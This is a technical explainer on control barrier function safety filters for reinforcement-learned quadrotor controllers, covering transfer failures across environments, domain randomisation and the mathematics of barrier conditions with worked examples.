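# Safety filters for learned drone controllers: what Lyapunov and barrier functions guarantee when a policy moves to a harder environment

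## Learned drone controllers and the safety filters placed behind them

A safety filter is a small program between a drone's controller and the rest of the vehicle. At every control step, it checks the controller's command against a mathematical condition for staying out of danger. If the command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged; otherwise, it sends the nearest command that does. Researchers put these filters behind controllers that have learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator. Such controllers can be good at their task, but they are neural networks, whose inner workings give engineers little basis for a proof of safety. Most of the work concerns the quadrotor, an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) with four rotors.

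### How a quadrotor moves

The four rotors of a quadrotor all push along the same axis of its body, and the flight computer can change only how fast each one spins. Speeding up all four lifts the drone, and speeding up the rotors on one side tilts it. The drone moves horizontally by tilting, so that part of the thrust points sideways. A drone that leans by 20 degrees while holding its height accelerates at about 3.6 metres per second squared. To brake, it must first tilt the other way, which takes time.

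*Simultaneous learning of state-to-state minimum-time planning and control* (2025) gives the full equations of motion, of which the one for velocity matters most here:

v' = R(q)(f_T + f_D)/m + g₀

Here v' is the rate of change of velocity, q the drone's orientation, f_T the combined thrust, f_D the air drag, m the mass and g₀ the acceleration due to gravity. The matrix R(q) converts directions in the drone's own axes into directions relative to the ground. The thrust always points the same way in the drone's own axes, so the orientation alone determines its direction relative to the ground.

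Flight software divides steering into layers, each of which sets a target for the one below. *Controller Diagrams*, in the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, shows the usual arrangement. The position controller multiplies the position error by a constant to get a target velocity. The velocity controller compares this with the drone's actual velocity to get a target acceleration. A conversion step then calculates the tilt and total thrust that would produce that acceleration. The attitude controller turns the tilt into target rotation rates, the rate controller acts on the error in those rates, and control allocation divides the result among the four motors.

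PX4 limits the velocity that the position controller can command. It does not limit the acceleration that the velocity controller commands, but it limits thrust in the next step and gives priority to vertical thrust. If T_max is the largest permitted thrust and T_z is the vertical component, the horizontal component can be at most √(T_max² − T_z²). A drone that is climbing hard may therefore accelerate sideways less than an upper layer commanded, so a proof about the commanded acceleration does not necessarily hold for the drone's actual motion.

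### Training a policy in a simulator

An engineer can design the upper layers by hand or train a replacement for them. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulated world and adjusts itself to score higher. At each step it receives an *observation*, a list of sensor readings and other numbers, and returns an *action*, the command. The simulator then moves the drone forward by a fraction of a second and returns a number, the *reward*. The function from observation to action is the *policy*, usually a neural network. Training searches for the network weights that maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and γ, a number a little below 1, makes earlier rewards count more.

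In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) trained policies to hold a 31.5-gram Crazyflie quadrotor at a fixed point. The basic observation has 22 numbers: three for position error, nine for orientation, three each for velocity and rotation, and four for the previous action. The network receives the last 32 observations together, which helps it allow for delays in the sensors and data links. The policy outputs the total thrust and three rates of rotation, which the drone's onboard controllers track. At each step the policy earns 4 points for still flying and loses 30 times the square of its distance from the target in metres, with smaller deductions for speed, spin and abrupt commands. It loses 100 points for a crash, which includes straying more than 0.6 metres. The simulator ran 8,192 drones in parallel, and each policy issued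 50 commands per simulated second.

Other learned policies act at higher or lower layers of the control chain. Naeem and Haque (2026), in *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, trained a policy to cross a field of obstacles at constant height. Its 18-number observation includes nine distance readings from a laser scanner that covers a 120-degree arc ahead of the drone. Its action is a change in speed and heading, which together amount to a desired velocity. At the bottom of the chain, the policy in *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025) sets the speeds of the four motors, with no conventional layer in between.

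This procedure does not forbid collisions. A crash lowers the score, but a policy that crashes rarely can still earn a high average. Some learning algorithms add an explicit limit on the expected total of some quantity, such as safety violations in a flight. A policy can meet that limit and still crash on some flights. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, point out that such a limit is weaker than a requirement that holds at every instant. It also differs from a requirement that the whole flight stay safe with a stated probability.

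### The model behind the filter

A policy can learn without anyone writing down how the drone moves. The filters discussed here depend on an explicit model. Its two ingredients are the *state* x, a list of numbers such as position and velocity that describes the drone at one moment, and the *command* u. Most of the theory assumes that they combine in the *control-affine* form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where x' is the rate of change of the state. The term f(x) is the drift, the way the state changes when the command is zero. The term g(x) determines how strongly, and in which directions, a command changes the state. "Affine" means that the command enters only through multiplication by g(x), never squared or inside some other function.

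*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) uses about the simplest useful model, a drone at fixed height whose command is its horizontal acceleration. With position p and velocity v, the model is p' = v and v' = u. The drift moves the drone at its current velocity, and the command changes that velocity. Naeem and Haque use an even simpler model in which the filter chooses the velocity directly, so p' = u and there is no drift. In both models, the lower layers handle the drone's tilt.

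The affine form makes the filter's arithmetic easy. Take any smooth function h of the state, for instance one that measures clearance from an obstacle. By the chain rule its rate of change is

h' = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

where ∇h(x) is the list of slopes of h in each direction of the state. Once the drone has measured x, everything on the right except u is a plain number. A rule such as "the clearance must not shrink too fast", which is roughly what a barrier condition is, then becomes a linear inequality in u, provided the command appears in h' at all. In Rahmadiansah's model it does not, because acceleration changes the velocity first and the position only afterwards, and he has to differentiate a second time to reach an inequality of the same kind.

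A *quadratic program* (QP) is the problem of minimising a squared distance, or a similar quadratic quantity, subject to linear constraints. In a safety filter it reads

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to a_j·u ≥ b_j for every j

where u_nom is the *nominal command*, the one that the policy proposes, and each pair a_j, b_j encodes one safety condition or one limit of the vehicle. For a command with two components there is a simple picture. Each inequality rules out everything on one side of a straight line, the lines together enclose a region of permitted commands, and the solver returns the point of that region nearest to u_nom. Suppose that an obstacle lies diagonally ahead, that the safety condition at this moment comes to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2, and that the policy proposes (3, 1). The sum is 4, which is too much, and the nearest permitted command is (2, 0). Had the policy proposed (1, 0), the filter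 would have let it through untouched.

If the region contains at least one point, the problem has exactly one solution. If the region is empty, the problem is *infeasible* and there is no command to send. Designers often guard against this with *slack*, an extra variable that allows a chosen constraint to be violated at a heavy penalty. A constraint with slack is no longer guaranteed to hold, so it matters which constraints get it.

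### Propose, correct, execute

In Naeem and Haque's loop, the policy reads the sensors and proposes a velocity. The filter estimates where nearby obstacles are, builds its constraints and solves the optimisation problem to get a corrected velocity. The drone applies that velocity, and the cycle repeats. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes the same split between controller and filter for cars, though its filter determines what is safe by predicting the car's future motion. That filter accepts commands from any control algorithm.

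Placing a safety filter behind a learned controller is attractive because it leaves little to verify. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to steer a quadrotor: a classical controller with eight adjustable constants, and a trained network of three layers with 256 units each, or more than 70,000 weights. Given equal access to information and tuning, the two performed about equally well in most tests, though the classical controller settled closer to its target and the network recovered faster from a bad start. An engineer can analyse the effect of eight constants on paper. Analysing the network is far harder, but *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025), which attributes the lack of strict safety to the black-box nature of such networks, describes a way to check one after training.

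Naeem and Haque's filter, by comparison, solves a problem with four unknowns (two velocity components and two slack variables) and seven constraints. One constraint, a cap on total speed, is quadratic rather than linear, so the problem is not strictly a quadratic program, but it is still short enough to read in a minute.

Another advantage is that the proof doesn't depend on the policy, because the filter's output meets the constraints whatever command comes in. According to *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the command may come from a controller that is "untrusted, aggressive, or whose safety characteristics are unverified". An engineer can retrain the policy, or replace it with a human pilot, and keep the filter. Rahmadiansah adds that the filter can be fitted to an existing outer controller without completely redesigning the layers that keep the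 drone upright.

### From a simple world to a harder one

Naeem and Haque build on the idea that if the safety proof does not depend on the policy, it should not matter where the policy learned to fly. They object that most earlier systems train the policy inside the filter's constraints, which ties it to one environment and typically means retraining when the scenario changes. Their own policy trains without a filter in a square 1,000 units on a side, with 20 fixed and 5 moving obstacles. They then add the filter and fly the policy, with no further training, in a square 100 units on a side with 40 fixed and 10 moving obstacles, which is 200 times as many obstacles per unit area. Using a policy in a new environment without further training is called *zero-shot transfer*. Both environments are simulations.

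A policy that proposes foolish commands in unfamiliar surroundings cannot by that alone break the filter's guarantee, but the proof also depends on other assumptions. Rahmadiansah's version assumes stationary obstacles of known size and position, a filter that has the drone's true position and velocity, and lower control layers fast enough that the requested acceleration can be treated as the actual one. It also assumes that the drone starts in a safe position and is not already closing on an obstacle too quickly, and that the quadratic program has a solution at every moment of the flight. These assumptions all concern the drone and its surroundings, which change when the policy moves to a harder environment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, reaches a similar view from the engineering side and lists fresh state estimates, feasible corrections and a fallback for failed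 optimisations as separate requirements.

A drone can also be safe in this sense without reaching its destination. When the policy performs poorly, a filter can keep the drone from hitting anything but leave it stuck in front of an obstacle until its battery runs down. Kushwaha and Biron list such deadlock as an open problem for barrier-based filters.

The claim that a filter "certifies" a drone can mean three things. It can refer to a theorem that a mathematical model of the drone never leaves a chosen set of safe states if certain assumptions hold. It can refer to a statistical bound, based on trials or other data, that limits the probability of failure with a stated level of confidence. Or it can refer to an aviation authority's approval for a particular aircraft to fly under particular conditions.

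Some results combine theorems with statistics. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) proves a limit on a quadrotor's tracking error, but the proof relies on a bound on model error that holds only with a chosen probability. Neither a theorem nor a run of successful trials amounts to permission to fly. Engineers hope to connect such evidence to approval through run-time assurance, the practice of guarding a complex controller with a simpler mechanism during operation. Hobbs and colleagues introduce the practice in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

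## How learned flight policies fail in environments they were not trained in

A *transfer failure* occurs when a policy that does its task well in the training environment fails at the same task in another environment, with no further training. Training adjusts a network only on the observations that the simulator produces, but the network returns a command for any other observation too. That command may be sensible if the situation resembles something from training, but training never evaluated it with a reward.

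The new environment can differ from the training environment in the layout of the surroundings, the sensing, the vehicle or the timing of commands. The drone may hit something, leave its permitted area, keep flying without reaching its goal, or lose control and tumble even in open space. Published failure rates often combine some of these outcomes and omit others.

### What a collision count misses

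Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained policies to fly to a target among four vertical cylinders, each 0.7 metres in radius. Their training objective was a penalty for poor flying plus λ times a safety penalty, which rises as the drone nears an obstacle. They tried several fixed values of λ, and a method that raises λ during training while the safety penalty exceeds a set limit and lowers it otherwise. Each policy then flew 10,240 simulated routes with an obstacle in the way.

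| Weight on safety | Flights with a collision | Flights that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 4 | 99.23% | 100% |
| λ = 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% |
| λ = 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% |
| λ adjusted during training | 0.44% | 100% |

The policy with λ = 4 reached its target on every flight, but it almost always flew through an obstacle on the way, which this simulator evidently allows. The policy with λ = 32 almost never hit anything, but it failed to reach the target on four in five flights. Ranked by collisions alone, the λ = 32 policy would place slightly above the policy with adjusted λ, which completed every flight.

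A collision can last a fraction of a second, so the group's safety cost measures the worst moments of a flight rather than the total. This cost correctly ranked pairs of flights, one with a collision and one without, 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for a running total.

Studies also define "collision" differently. Tan and colleagues count one only when the drone's centre of mass enters an obstacle, so a rotor strike goes uncounted. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025), which raced two drones through gates, also counts leaving a box 10 metres long, 10 wide and 7 high as a collision. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) deducts 50 points for a collision and 20 for leaving the safe zone, but its separate safety cost combines collisions and severe boundary violations in one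 signal. The definition of arrival varies too. Zhang, Gao and colleagues require the drone to come within 0.5 metres of the goal, Tan and colleagues require 0.2 metres, and *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) accepts 5 metres. These differences make success rates hard to compare across studies.

### A different layout

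Tan and colleagues tested the effect of density by doubling the number of obstacles from four to eight and cutting the minimum gap between them from 1.4 metres to 0.5. They compared their policy with one trained by an existing method that uses a fixed collision penalty. The fixed-penalty policy had reached every target without a collision among four obstacles, but it reached only 58.3 per cent of targets among eight, in 2,112 trials. It failed in narrow passages and at targets close to an obstacle, probably because it had learned to keep more distance from obstacles than these spaces allowed. In 95 per cent of the earlier flights, it had stayed at least 0.665 metres away from them.

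The policy with adjusted λ still reached 99.0 per cent of the targets, but that figure measures only arrivals. In one flight in twenty, the drone's centre went at least 19 centimetres inside an obstacle.

Very small and very large obstacles cause different problems. A thin pole covers few pixels in a depth image, and noise or compression can erase it. A very large obstacle fills the image and hides the free space behind it, so a policy that reacts only to the current frame may oscillate or reverse its detour. Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *CMRL*, trained a policy in a single environment with obstacles of ordinary size and tested it on obstacles from 1 centimetre to 5 metres in diameter. The policy uses earlier images as well as the current one, and its image encoder learns to account for the drone's width. Its success rate was 0.47 higher than that of the best competing method among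 the smallest obstacles, and 0.29 higher among the largest. Since no rate can exceed 1, the competing method failed in at least 47 per cent of its flights among the smallest obstacles.

Policies whose reward depends on straight-line distance to the target get stuck in dead ends. Such a policy flies into a U-shaped trap because its reward increases with every metre inward and would fall if it backed out. Zhang, Lei and colleagues replaced this distance with the length of the shortest path around the obstacles, which they computed in advance for each training scene. In eight new scenes at 5 metres per second, the success rate without a safety filter rose from 35 to 67.75 per cent.

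A policy also needs to anticipate where moving obstacles will be, and a single image doesn't show their velocities. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a group of drones in an unfamiliar maze with moving obstacles. The success rate was 0.75, compared with 0.80 to 1.00 in the other mazes with published figures, and the collision rate was 0.10. If both rates count whole episodes, at least 15 per cent of the episodes failed without a collision.

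Policies sometimes cope with motion they never trained on. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, trained a quadrotor to tilt and fly through narrow, stationary openings. The quadrotor also flew through a frame that a person moved by hand.

### Different sensing

Wu and colleagues' drone flies through a narrow opening using one camera and its onboard motion sensors, with no outside measurement of its position. The opening is 20 centimetres by 60, which leaves 5 centimetres on either side of the drone's thin profile. The drone got through in 29 of 30 real flights when the opening was rolled sideways by up to 60 degrees, and in 27 of 30 at steeper angles.

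Openings pitched forwards or backwards were harder, because the frame sometimes left the camera's view as the drone pitched to match. A separately trained policy succeeded in all 15 trials at 30 degrees, 12 of 15 at 45 degrees and 11 of 15 at 60 degrees. In most failures, the top of the drone hit the frame. The policy has no direct measurement of the drone's speed and controls it less precisely once the opening is out of view.

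A narrow field of view also limits fast flight. A quadrotor pitches to accelerate or brake, which points a fixed camera at the ground or the sky. Zhang, Lei and colleagues found that the success rate of DiffPhys, an earlier vision-based policy, fell from 75 per cent at 3 metres per second to 17.5 per cent at 9. They attribute the drop mainly to the lost view, but higher speed also leaves less time to react, and the test does not separate the two effects.

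Noise causes a more gradual decline in performance. Wu and colleagues first used a brightly lit frame that software could detect by colour, then an unlit one that a small neural network had to find against unfamiliar backgrounds. The network produced ragged outlines and occasional false detections. The drone still succeeded in most trials when it started 2 to 4 metres away, but it failed more often from greater distances, where early errors had more time to build up.

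Depth cameras can also lose patches of the image during fast manoeuvres. Zhang, Lei and colleagues blank out random pixels during training, and in real flight they fill the holes from the surrounding pixels.

### A different vehicle and different timing

A policy learns how its commands translate into motion on one particular drone, real or simulated. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025), the policy outputs a desired thrust per unit of mass, and software converts this into motor commands. If the software uses the wrong mass, thrust coefficient or battery voltage, the drone persistently gets too much or too little thrust.

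Ferede and colleagues trained networks for a 3-inch racing drone and for a 5-inch one with about twice the thrust-to-weight ratio. In simulation, networks tuned to one drone crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of runs on the other. A network trained on a single fixed model did poorly even on the drone it was trained for. The 3-inch drone's network passed 46 gates in 12 seconds of simulation, but only 5, 5 and 7 in three real flights.

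Some differences between training and flight matter much less. The group flew each network three times as the battery ran down, and a network trained with some variation in the model passed 39, 39 and 38 gates. In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a Crazyflie flew a figure-eight, and overstating the motors' response time by 30 per cent in the simulator raised the average tracking error only from 0.028 to 0.036 metres.

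A policy can fly well in simulation using commands that a real vehicle cannot follow, and the real vehicle can then lose control. Chen and colleagues give the example of a policy that jumps from full thrust to none in one step. They prevent such jumps by penalising changes between successive commands. When they smoothed the commands with a standard low-pass filter instead, the policy failed at all three test speeds.

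Delay causes a drone to act on commands chosen for an earlier situation. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* reports a lag of about 200 milliseconds in a simulated attitude controller that tracked only the desired orientation. A drone flying at 5 metres per second travels one metre in that time. Adding the desired rotation rate made the lag negligible.

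How often the controller sends commands also matters. When Chen and colleagues ran their controller at 50 commands per second instead of 100, the error on the figure-eight doubled from 0.028 to 0.056 metres. On a fast star-shaped course with sharp corners, the error barely changed.

### One policy in a second simulator and on a real drone

Moving a policy to another simulator changes both the vehicle and the timing at once. The policy with adjusted λ was trained in a simple simulator that assumes the drone achieves each commanded rotation rate within one step. Tan and colleagues then flew it without further training in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with the PX4 autopilot handling the lower control layers.

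Over 100 trajectories, the root-mean-square position error between Gazebo and the training simulator was 0.369 metres. The deepest incursion into an obstacle on each flight averaged 18.8 millimetres in Gazebo, with a worst case of 97.1 millimetres, compared with an average of 0.1 millimetres in the training simulator. The group suspects that unmodelled noise and differences in the low-level controller caused the discrepancy, and suggests training with slightly enlarged obstacles to compensate. A 10-centimetre margin would have covered every incursion by the drone's centre of mass in this test, but it would not have allowed for the width of the drone's body.

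The group then repeated ten of these cases, a tenth of the total, with a physical quadrotor and recorded no incursions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a policy that fails one flight in four still has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. In a longer test, the drone flew a circuit of 12 legs among four cylinders, where the narrowest corridor was 1.01 metres wide. It reached all 12 waypoints but entered a cylinder on one leg, by up to 8 centimetres.

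These flights test the policy's control of a real vehicle much more than its ability to find obstacles. The policy received the exact position and radius of every cylinder, and a motion-capture system helped track the drone. The cylinders were virtual, and the physical objects that represented them matched them only approximately.

### Randomising the simulator or measuring the drone

The most common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains the policy in many slightly different simulations. Before each episode, or every few episodes, the simulator draws its parameters at random from chosen ranges, and training maximises the average reward over the draws. In a typical example, *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the thrust coefficient, moment coefficient and inertia by up to 10 per cent, pushes the drone with random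 forces of up to a tenth of its weight, and adds noise to the sensor readings.

Training can also randomise appearance and layout. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) randomised lighting, backgrounds and the look of the gates, then flew the resulting network on a real drone. In *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, training with random obstacle positions raised the success rate by almost 19 per cent over training with fixed ones.

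In *system identification*, engineers measure the real drone and set the simulator to match. *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors* (2022) describes a related method that fits the simulator's parameters to real-world data.

Chen and colleagues compared the two remedies in real flights on the figure-eight. With all parameters at their measured values and no randomisation, the average error was 0.028 metres. They then altered one parameter at a time in the training simulator, with these errors in metres:

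| Parameter | 30% too high | 30% too high, varied by ±30% | Measured, varied by ±30% | Measured, varied by ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | failed | failed | 0.066 | 0.041 |
| Inertia | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
| Motor response time | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| Thrust coefficient | 0.107 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.034 |

Randomisation kept the policy with the wrong thrust coefficient from failing. It helped little in other cases, and randomising around correctly measured values always increased the error. A policy that must work for many drones cannot be tuned as closely to the one it controls.

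Ferede and colleagues found a similar trade-off at racing speed, but some randomisation was essential. Without it, the 3-inch drone passed only 5 to 7 gates, compared with 38 or 39 when training varied every parameter by up to 10 per cent. At 30 per cent it still passed 37 gates, but its average speed fell from about 7.1 to 6.4 metres per second. A general network trained on ranges wide enough for both drones flew both successfully, passing 31 gates on the smaller one.

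Wu and colleagues tested which kinds of randomisation their drone needed in training. To avoid crash damage, they flew a real quadrotor in empty space while a computer generated images of an imaginary opening. Policies that received exact position data performed almost as well when the group removed one kind of randomisation. Policies that relied on images did much worse at tilts of 60 and 80 degrees when training left out either random pushes or random variation in the drone's response to commands. They drifted sideways into the frame or lost height while tilting. Randomising the delay helped little, which the group attributes to the drone's lag being only about 20 milliseconds.

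Many projects combine the two remedies. *E2E-Fly* (2026) uses system identification, delay compensation, randomisation and simulated sensor noise, and reports nearly equal performance in simulation and real flight.

### Why wider training proves nothing outside its range

Tests of randomisation usually draw parameters from the same ranges as training. *GzDRL* (2026) trained policies to balance a pendulum on a quadrotor, with and without variations of up to 10 per cent in mass, inertia and motor response. In 1,000 test episodes with random variations, the policy trained with variations averaged a reward of 643, and the policy trained without them averaged 440. This is good evidence about drones within 10 per cent of the model, but little evidence about a drone that is 20 per cent heavier.

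Performance can collapse just outside the range of parameters a policy was trained on. Ferede and colleagues' networks, trained with 30 per cent variation around the parameters of either a 3-inch or a 5-inch drone, crashed in nearly every run on the other drone. The 3-inch drone's normalised thrust coefficient is 14.3, so its range reaches up to 18.6. The 5-inch drone's is 27.1, so its range reaches down to 19.0. The two ranges almost touch for this parameter, but they lie farther apart for some others.

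A policy can fail even when the real drone's parameters lie inside the range used in training, because training optimises the average reward over all draws and can neglect some of them. Chen and colleagues set the mass 30 per cent too high and then varied it by 30 per cent, giving a range of 0.91 to 1.69 times the true value. The policy failed even though the true mass was inside that range, near the light end. Randomisation also covers only the differences that an engineer thought to include.

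Theory offers limited help in predicting how much performance a drone policy will lose between simulation and reality. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a pole on a moving cart, observes that the known bounds on this loss under randomisation all seem to require a finite set of actions. A quadrotor's thrust and rotation rates vary continuously, so these bounds probably don't apply to it.

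Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, λ stays bounded during training and training keeps returning to policies whose safety cost is below the limit or arbitrarily close to it. The theorem does not rule out a collision on any particular flight or extend to new layouts. The group set the limit at 0.35, but the finished policy's safety cost averaged 0.571 on the 10,240 test routes. Those routes may have been harder than the training routes because each had an obstacle in the way.

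## Barrier functions and what they prove about staying safe

A safety filter needs a definition of danger that a computer can evaluate many times a second. Barrier methods use a function h of the drone's state that is positive where the drone is safe, negative where it is not, and zero on the border. The *safe set* is the set of all states x with h(x) ≥ 0. For a drone at position p and a round obstacle centred at c, Rahmadiansah uses

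h = ‖p − c‖² − d²

where d adds up the obstacle's radius, the radius of a circle drawn around the drone, and a safety margin. Some authors, including Kushwaha and Biron, give h the opposite sign, so that negative values mean safety.

A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the theory, defines safety as this property. Checking it directly would mean working out every possible flight. With a barrier function h, it is enough to check an inequality on the rate of change of h.

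### The barrier condition and its proof

A drone can leave the safe set only by crossing the border, so checking that h' ≥ 0 wherever h = 0 is a good test for a finished system. It is a poor rule for a filter, because the filter would do nothing until the drone reached the border and would then have to change the command abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) note in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that control laws of this kind are discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. Requiring h' ≥ 0 everywhere is too strict, since a drone 100 metres from an obstacle could then never move closer to it.

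Control barrier functions use a condition between these two:

h' ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. Far from the obstacle, h is large and may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as h decreases, and at the border the condition becomes h' ≥ 0.

The proof compares h with a quantity that decays at exactly the permitted rate. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

(e^(αt)h)' = e^(αt)(h' + αh) ≥ 0

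The term in brackets is never negative, because that is the barrier condition rearranged. The product e^(αt)h therefore never falls below its starting value h(0), and dividing by e^(αt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

If h(0) is zero or positive, the right-hand side is never negative, so h is never negative either. With h(0) = 21 and α = 1 per second, h is at least 7.7 after one second and at least 1.0 after three.

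The algebra also works when h(0) is negative, provided that the condition holds outside the safe set too. The inequality then limits the size of the violation at each later moment, because h must stay at or above a negative bound that rises exponentially towards zero. It does not limit how long the violation lasts, since a system that recovers at exactly the required rate approaches the border without ever reaching it. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues stress the practical value of this return towards the safe set, since noise and modelling errors can push a real machine over the border.

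To get a rule for commands, substitute the control-affine model x' = f(x) + g(x)u into h':

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

A function h is a *control barrier function* (CBF) if, at every state in a region containing the safe set, at least one allowed command u satisfies this inequality. The general definition replaces αh with α(h), where α can be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0.

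The main theorem in the 2019 survey also requires that the slope ∇h not vanish on the border of the safe set and that the controller be *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that the command changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state. Under these conditions, any controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the safe set.

The continuity requirement matters because without it a system can have several possible futures from the same state. For example, if h' = −√|h|, a system starting at the border can either stay at h = 0 forever or leave the safe set along h = −t²/4, even though h' is zero at the border.

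The CBF condition is also necessary for safety when the safe set is closed and bounded and ∇h does not vanish on its border. If some controller can keep the system inside such a set, then h satisfies the condition on that set for a suitable function α(h). The space outside a round obstacle is unbounded, so this result does not cover it directly, but the condition is easy to check there when the command is a velocity.

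### A drone flying straight at an obstacle

Suppose a drone is at (0, 0) and an obstacle is centred at (5, 0), with d = 2 and all distances in metres. The command is the velocity, so p' = u, and α is 1 per second. The policy outputs (6, 0), which would take the drone to the border in half a second.

The distance to the centre is 5, so h = 25 − 4 = 21. The slope of h is 2(p − c) = (−10, 0), which gives h' = −10u₁, where u₁ is the forward speed. The barrier condition is −10u₁ ≥ −21, or u₁ ≤ 2.1. The nearest permitted command to (6, 0) is (2.1, 0), so the filter cuts the forward speed from 6 metres per second to 2.1.

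With only one constraint, a·u ≥ b, the filter doesn't need a numerical solver. When the nominal command breaks the constraint, Rahmadiansah's formula gives the corrected command directly:

u = u_nom + [(b − a·u_nom)/‖a‖²]a

In this example a = (−10, 0), b = −21 and a·u_nom = −60. The factor in square brackets is 0.39, and the correction is (−3.9, 0), which points directly away from the obstacle's centre. The constraint does not include the sideways speed, so if the policy had proposed (6, 3), the filter would have returned (2.1, 3) and the drone would have begun to move sideways past the obstacle.

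If the policy keeps proposing (6, 0), the limit tightens as the drone approaches:

| Drone's forward position (m) | Distance to centre (m) | h | Forward speed allowed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 21 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The drone keeps getting closer to the border at 3 metres but never reaches it. Because it always flies at the limit, h equals 21e^(−t) exactly, and after five seconds the drone is about 3.5 centimetres from the border.

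The designer sets how cautious the filter is by choosing α. At the starting point, α = 0.5 would allow 1.05 metres per second and α = 2 would allow 4.2, and the proof holds for both. The form of h also affects the allowed speed. The plain distance to the border, h = ‖p − c‖ − 2, describes the same safe set, but with α = 1 it would allow 3 metres per second instead of 2.1.

### From differential equations to a filter

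Mitio Nagumo published the basic result behind barrier functions in German in 1942, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated it into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Nagumo wanted to know when the solutions of a differential equation stay in a given region. For a closed set, he found a necessary and sufficient condition. From every point in the set, there must be other points of the set, at slightly later times, almost exactly in the direction the system is moving. If the set is the region where h ≥ 0, for a smooth function h with a non-zero slope at the border, this condition becomes h' ≥ 0 at the border.

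If the equations are merely continuous, the condition guarantees only that at least one solution stays in the set. Nagumo needed an extra assumption, similar to Lipschitz continuity, to show that every solution does.

The last part of Nagumo's paper compares a system of equations with a single equation for one quantity. If that quantity is −h and the single equation describes exponential decay, the comparison gives h' ≥ −αh for a system without commands. The 2019 survey credits the idea of imposing such a condition throughout the safe set to viability theory, a later field that used h' ≥ −h. Nagumo's theorem already contains the idea implicitly. Other mathematicians rediscovered his border condition around 1970.

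Computer scientists and control engineers returned to the problem when they needed to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) used a function B that is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every starting state, and not increasing wherever B = 0. If such a function exists, the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one. The method avoids computing all the states the system could reach, and it can allow for unknown disturbances within stated limits. For systems described by polynomials, a computer can search for B.

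The conditions as written have a small gap. Suppose a point moves from x = −1 to an unsafe state at x = 1 with constant speed x' = 1. The function B = x³ meets all three conditions, because its rate of change, 3x², is zero at x = 0, yet the point still reaches the unsafe state. The later requirement that the slope be nonzero on the border excludes such functions.

A barrier certificate verifies a finished system but does not help a controller choose a command. *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions* (Wieland and Allgöwer, 2007) extended the idea to systems with commands. According to the 2019 survey, its definition effectively required that some command achieve h' ≥ 0. This is stricter than necessary away from the border.

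The quadratic program came from work on cars. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2014) required a car to keep a distance from the car ahead, in metres, of at least half its speed in kilometres per hour. The program could relax the driver's preferred speed but not this distance rule, so the car would slow down when the two conflicted. The barrier was a function such as 1/h, which grows without limit near the border of the safe set, and the program allowed it to grow only at a controlled rate.

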